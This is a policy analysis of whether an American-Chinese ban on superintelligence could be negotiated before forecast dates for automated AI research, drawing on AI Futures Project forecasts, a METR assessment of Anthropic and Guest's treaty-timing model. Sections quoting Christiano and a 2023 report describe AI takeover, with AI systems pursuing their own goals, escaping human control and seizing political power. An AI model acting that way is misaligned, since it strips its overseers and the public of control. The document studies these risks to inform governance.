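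The statistical studies have a similar gap. Moser and Rose looked only at trade agreements that governments signed. Lechner and Wüthrich found that differences between countries' earlier agreements made them less likely to start talks but did not make the talks longer. Figures for how long negotiations took therefore leave out many of the hardest disputes, and the superintelligence campaign has not yet led to negotiations.

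### Rating a ban on superintelligence

| Factor | Position in December 2026 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign interval | Nearly 4 years so far | Short by past standards |
| Negotiation interval | Not started | – |
| Hegemon's support | None; Trump rejects global rules | Strongly unfavourable |
| Shock | Hugging Face incident; no change in the American position | Weak so far |
| Forum | None with a mandate; an American-Chinese dialogue exists | Unfavourable |
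| Producers | Few companies, mainly in two countries | Favourable |
| Substitutes | Existing and specialised AI | Mixed |
| Verification | Proposals for tracking chips, largely untried | Unfavourable |
| Main possessors | Neither has accepted a ban | Strongly unfavourable |

Of the factors in the table, the small number of producers most favors a fast ban on superintelligence. A deal could start with two governments, which by Moser and Rose's estimates would be easier than talks among many, although the two are rivals from different regions. But AI may still be hard to inspect. Schwab, comparing nuclear agreements with other arms control, describes AI as geographically concentrated but without adequate means of physical inspection. Scher's draft treaty is meant to get around this by tracking chips, which are physical objects.

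Some oversight could begin before a treaty. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, reviews inspection systems in past arms control agreements and recommends that governments first oversee their own laboratories directly and build international bodies later. Voluntary promises would be quicker still but are unreliable. Andersson Sundén and colleagues cite an assessment which found that companies kept, on average, 53 per cent of the AI commitments they had made to the White House.

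Superintelligence may have good substitutes for civilian uses, since a ban would let people keep using current AI, and specialised systems might supply many of the medical and scientific benefits. These substitutes are less likely to satisfy defence ministries. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the United States and China are investing so heavily because AI could greatly increase a state's power. A government that wants superintelligence to get ahead of its rivals cannot get the same advantage from a weaker system.

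Campaigners could try to negotiate a ban without the states that object. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) urges states to stop waiting for consensus on military AI and build a coalition that can act. On superintelligence, a coalition without the United States and China might agree on a treaty almost as quickly as supporters of the landmine ban did. But the treaty would have real force only if its members controlled something that developers of superintelligence needed, as members of the ozone treaty controlled access to their own markets.

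An expiry date might make talks between the two main possessors easier. Bearce and colleagues' findings suggest that governments would agree sooner to a halt lasting a few years than to the permanent ban in Senator Sanders's bill. But they would then have to renew the halt just as better chips and methods were making it more valuable to leave.

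## Whether a treaty could arrive before the dates AI forecasters give

Some forecasters now expect AI to be able to take over AI research during 2027. According to a detailed estimate from 2023, an American-Chinese treaty on AI would take about four years from when leaders become seriously alarmed. If both are right, a treaty would come too late. It would be much more likely to come in time if the dangerous systems arrived in the 2030s, or if companies and governments slowed the work down before a treaty was signed.

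### The AI Futures Project's dates

The AI Futures Project is a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent over the course of 2027. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) reports that all of the group's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

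The group's forecast dates changed a lot during 2026. Its earlier updates focused on an easier milestone, the Automated Coder, which is reached when a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
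| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

The April change came largely from data on the length of the longest coding tasks AI can complete, measured by the time they would take a person. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimate of how long this length takes to double from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5 months.

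The medians alone don't show how unsure the forecasters were. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave the date by which each forecaster was 90 per cent confident that the Automated Coder would have arrived. Kokotajlo's was April 2030, Halstead's January 2050 and Lifland's October 2070. Less than three months later, all three expected a harder milestone within about a year.

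### What METR found at Anthropic

The November change came mainly from one study. METR, which evaluates AI models, had staff working at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

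The main measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI's contribution alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. In August, even with their most aggressive model, they had forecast less than a 4 per cent chance of a figure that high by November.

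Earlier estimates in 2026 were lower, and some measured other things. In February METR (2026) reported that its experiment on software developers no longer produced reliable results. Developers increasingly refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. In July a METR researcher, Kwa (2026), used Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could get done, though some colleagues disagreed.

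Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces the later estimates of the speed-up. AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's documents on its new models put the figure at 1.5 or more in late September, then at about 1.7. METR reached 1.9 by including unreleased Anthropic models. Based on public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace.

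Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The redactions include the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Anthropic had reason to look advanced before selling shares to the public, but it also had reason not to alarm regulators, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

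A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already passed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Why a doubled pace matters

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in the speed of research. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

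AI improves through better software and more computing power. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, so faster software progress must have. For the overall rate of progress to double, software has to improve three times as fast if it normally accounts for half of progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it accounts for two-thirds.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so doubling their speed does not double their discoveries. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in software. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for software, which gives four to nine times for labour. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times, and Anthropic's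 staff informally report about twelve.

If better AI keeps speeding up the research that produces better AI, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But this result depends on how much research progress is assumed to come from labour and how much from experiments. If experiments matter more than assumed, faster researchers will spend more of their time waiting for computers to run them.

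Lifland and colleagues tried several other methods of turning METR's estimate into a date for SAR.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
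| Run the group's full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These methods all rely on data from a single company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The earliest date comes from keeping only the model runs that matched METR's estimate. The full model had given that estimate a low probability, so the date depends on the model's most unusual runs. When the forecasters also required the runs to match a slower pace in May 2026, the date moved later.

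### Christiano's three-year warning

Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, opened a series of lectures in Toronto on 9 November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) also quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would control events on Earth and a president would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, after whom the lectures are named, gave a similarly grim message at the event.

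Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put it near 50 per cent over three years if the laboratories take no proactive steps. His estimate for superintelligence within a year is higher, at one in three, because a takeover also requires people to lose control of the system. He is not confident that they would keep control, and told Patel in an interview that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

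### The case for later dates

METR's estimate might be too high, or might not apply to the work that matters most. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. An SAR would have to be better than the best people at choosing which research questions to pursue, which has no clear answer.

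The acceleration might also have a temporary cause. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in the spring of 2026, raised the worry that one impressive Anthropic model reflected an unusually large and unsustainable increase in computing power. METR's later findings count against that explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures but traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. That acceleration may also be temporary, because a new method can raise the pace for a while without making each later improvement come faster.

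Companies may also find it harder to keep adding chips and staff. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, expected growth in both to slow, which would delay progress unless automation made up the difference.

Mowshowitz's middle position seems well supported. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also warns that small errors in estimating the rate of acceleration can shift the date a great deal. Such errors could make the date earlier or later.

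### How well forecasters have done

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares about 18 months of results with predictions by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events). Several of its figures come from LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025.

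| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
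| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months usually came within six to eighteen. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

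*AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, and by August the group had raised its estimate to 70 to 90 per cent. In November the group's forecasters calculated that AI was speeding up research by an amount forecast in the scenario for five months later.

This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that progress will soon return to normal. It is weaker evidence about when an SAR will arrive, because none of these questions was about one. Someone who predicts benchmark scores correctly can still misjudge how much harder the remaining parts of research are. The AI Futures Project also changed its own dates by years within a few months, so planning around any single date would be unwise.

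### The milestone that matters for a ban

A ban on superintelligence could in principle take effect at any time before what Mowshowitz calls the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Nobody knows when that point will come, and people might not recognise it until it has passed, so the arrival of an SAR is a more practical deadline.

Once a company has an SAR, it can use many copies to build better AI, so Mowshowitz expects much more powerful systems to follow quickly. The copies could also find ways to train dangerous models with less computing power, which would weaken a treaty that relies on counting chips. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training method for an SAR built in the near future, and perhaps the model itself. Governments would then have to stop two countries that already had the technology, when a few months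 earlier they could have kept both from getting it.

A ban would still be possible after this deadline, because an SAR would need data centres, and governments could shut those down as long as they kept control of them. But they might learn about the SAR late, since companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them. To be safe, a ban would need to be working before an SAR arrived.

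### How Guest estimated the time to a treaty

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated how long the United States and China would take to agree on limits on dangerous training runs. The proposed agreement would forbid companies and governments from training AI systems that seemed likely to be powerful and hard to control. Inspectors would visit data centres, chips would keep records of their use, and members would stop exporting advanced chips to non-members.

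Guest counted time from a "risk awareness moment", the point after which concern about extreme AI risk is high enough to make extreme measures possible. Such a moment does not guarantee that governments will act. Guest thought talks might start even if only one country was alarmed, because that country could offer the other trade or security concessions in return for joining.

To estimate the length of the talks, Guest averaged five groups of past agreements, known as reference classes.

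| Reference class | What it times | Mean (years) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-Soviet and American-Russian nuclear arms control | Start of talks to signature | 3.4 | 10% |
| First agreements on each main category of nuclear weapons | Start of talks to signature | 3.9 | 20% |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the agreement's entry into force | 9.4 | 20% |
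| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | First written proposal to signature | 2.9 | 20% |
| Multilateral security agreements proposed by a great power since 1945 | First written proposal to signature | 3.2 | 30% |

The weighted average of the means is 0.34 + 0.78 + 1.88 + 0.58 + 0.96 = 4.54, or about 4.5 years. The safeguards agreements account for more than two-fifths of this. They are also the poorest match, because their times are measured to entry into force and few of the countries involved were in a hurry. Without them, and with the other weights rescaled, the average is 3.3 years.

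The last two classes overlap because the security agreements are a subset of the multilateral agreements. Together they make up half the weight, but they provide less evidence than two independent classes would.

Guest then used judgement to adjust the average. Frightened leaders would probably negotiate faster than usual, though they might wait until they knew which safety measures worked. Guest's final estimate was four years from the risk awareness moment to a signed agreement, with a 90 per cent interval of two to eight years. Guest thought there was a 70 per cent chance that countries would be following the agreement, formally or informally, within six months of signing it.

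The interval's upper end of eight years looks too low. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes intrusive inspections, took 13 years to negotiate. Leaders would be much more frightened of AI after a risk awareness moment than they were of chemical weapons, but disputes about inspections could still make an AI treaty take longer than eight years.

### A worked example

Guest imagined the possible durations as roughly lognormal, with most near the middle and a few much longer. A lognormal curve with a median of four years and 90 per cent of values between two and eight years fits the estimate exactly. The chance of a signature within *t* years is then Φ((ln *t* − ln 4) / 0.42), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

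The chance of meeting a deadline depends on when it falls. The two sets of weights below are illustrative and are not anyone's forecast. The first puts half the weight on a deadline one year away, close to the AI Futures Project's view. The second puts half on a deadline ten years away and none on deadlines less than three years away.

| Deadline | Chance of signing by then | Weight, short deadlines | Contribution | Weight, longer deadlines | Contribution |
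|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.05% | 50% | 0.03% | – | – |
| 3 years | 25% | 30% | 7.4% | 20% | 4.9% |
| 5 years | 70% | 20% | 14.0% | 30% | 21.1% |
| 10 years | 99% | – | – | 50% | 49.3% |
| Total | | | About 21% | | About 75% |

Governments sign in time in about 21 per cent of cases with the short deadlines, almost entirely because some of those deadlines are three or five years away. By Guest's estimate, the chance of signing in time is about one in two thousand if the deadline is one year away and 5 per cent if it is two years away.

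These figures assume that serious talks take place. Guest gave that a 40 per cent chance, even if the public and policymakers in the two countries had a risk awareness moment and there was an organised push for an agreement. The estimate combines a 60 per cent chance that the United States and its allies would settle on what they wanted with a 70 per cent chance that they would then negotiate seriously with China. Multiplying the earlier figures by 40 per cent lowers the chance of a treaty in time to about 9 per cent with the short deadlines and 30 per cent with the longer ones.

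Both results hold only if the risk awareness moment has already come. As of December 2026 that is doubtful, at least in Washington, where the president still rejects global rules on AI. Each month of delay leaves negotiators less time before the forecast dates.

### How much the assumptions matter

The table below changes one assumption at a time. All the figures come before multiplying by the 40 per cent chance of serious talks.

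| Assumption | Short deadlines | Longer deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 21% | 75% |
| The risk awareness moment is still a year away | 12% | 65% |
| The treaty takes six months to start working after signature | 16% | 70% |
| Fear cuts the median time to 18 months | 57% | 99% |

Fear makes the largest difference, but the bans that followed shocks most quickly used texts diplomats had already worked out. Neither the United States nor China has adopted a draft AI treaty as its position. Even if the median time to a treaty were 18 months, governments would meet a one-year deadline only about 17 per cent of the time.

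Other weaknesses mostly make the results too optimistic. All five reference classes include only completed agreements and leave out talks that collapsed. Guest's method also assumes that serious talks always succeed eventually unless disaster comes first. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a reason to doubt that.

Few of the agreements in the reference classes are bans. Some only limited how many weapons each side could keep, and many of the multilateral agreements covered subjects much less contentious than a halt to superintelligence.

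The 40 per cent figure is especially uncertain. Guest looked for data on how often countries end up making a proposed agreement, found none that were suitable, and relied on judgement. Using 20 per cent instead would halve the final results, and using 80 per cent would double them.

The calculation also treats the deadline and the speed of talks as unrelated, but rapid progress in AI could both bring the deadline closer and frighten leaders into acting. A treaty would be more likely to arrive in time if fear sped up talks by more than progress shortened the deadline, and less likely if leaders became alarmed only when a company was about to build an SAR.

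### The 2023 follow-up

Later in 2023, a follow-up report by the Bristol AI Safety Centre tried to answer the question Guest had left open, whether there would be enough time. It estimated a chance of at least 40 per cent that governments can put an agreement in place before it stops being useful. Guest's 40 per cent is for a different event, the start of serious talks.

The report used Guest's estimate of four years, although its writer had first guessed one to two. It estimated that full oversight would take another six to twelve months to set up, or one to three months with enough preparation. It gave a 60 per cent chance of a risk awareness moment by 2026 if one had not already happened. The Hugging Face incident is the kind of warning the report described, but it has not yet changed the American position.

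An agreement could stop being useful in several ways. According to the report, an uncontrolled AI would very likely gain political power within a year of the arrival of "transformative" AI, meaning AI that raises world economic growth above 20 per cent a year. The report also gave a 60 to 80 per cent chance that economies would become too dependent on AI to regulate it, perhaps two years before that. A less likely possibility was that AI would stop needing many chips, which would make limits on computing power pointless.

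The report's optimistic conclusion depended on slow AI progress. It cited a review of forecasts with a median date of 2045 for transformative AI, and said the technology was unlikely to arrive soon. A four-year negotiation would fit easily into the more than twenty years this allowed. The 2045 median now looks much too late for planning a ban, since forecasters with good recent records expect AI to automate its own research in the next few years. The chance of having enough time should therefore be lower than the report estimated, unless governments have become much quicker to agree.

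### An interim halt

All these calculations use a fixed deadline, but people could delay it by developing AI more slowly. Lifland and colleagues want the companies to pause together first, with an international agreement to follow. A pause could begin informally, without a treaty, as the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 did.

The next table shows how an immediate halt would change the short deadlines. It assumes that all dangerous work stops, that talks continue at Guest's pace, and that AI progress later resumes where it left off.

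| Length of halt | New deadlines | Chance of signing in time, given serious talks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 3 and 5 years | 21% |
| 1 year | 2, 4 and 6 years | 34% |
| 2 years | 3, 5 and 7 years | 52% |
| 3 years | 4, 6 and 8 years | 69% |

Halving the pace of progress would also help, by doubling the time left before each deadline and raising the chance to about 47 per cent. Christiano's proposal would probably slow progress rather than stop it. He wants laboratories to pause improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, but they could still make AI more capable by using more chips.

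A real halt would probably gain less time than the table suggests. Companies could keep buying chips during it, then catch up quickly when it ended. A secret project could continue throughout. Leaders might also feel less urgency once the immediate danger receded. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing lasted nearly three years without producing a treaty.

On the other hand, governments that had agreed to stop would already have accepted the hardest part of a ban. Guest's 40 per cent estimate for serious talks would then be too low, because the two countries would have to negotiate how to maintain and verify the halt. A company could also pause without its government's permission, but its rivals would gain ground and the deadline would barely move unless they paused too.
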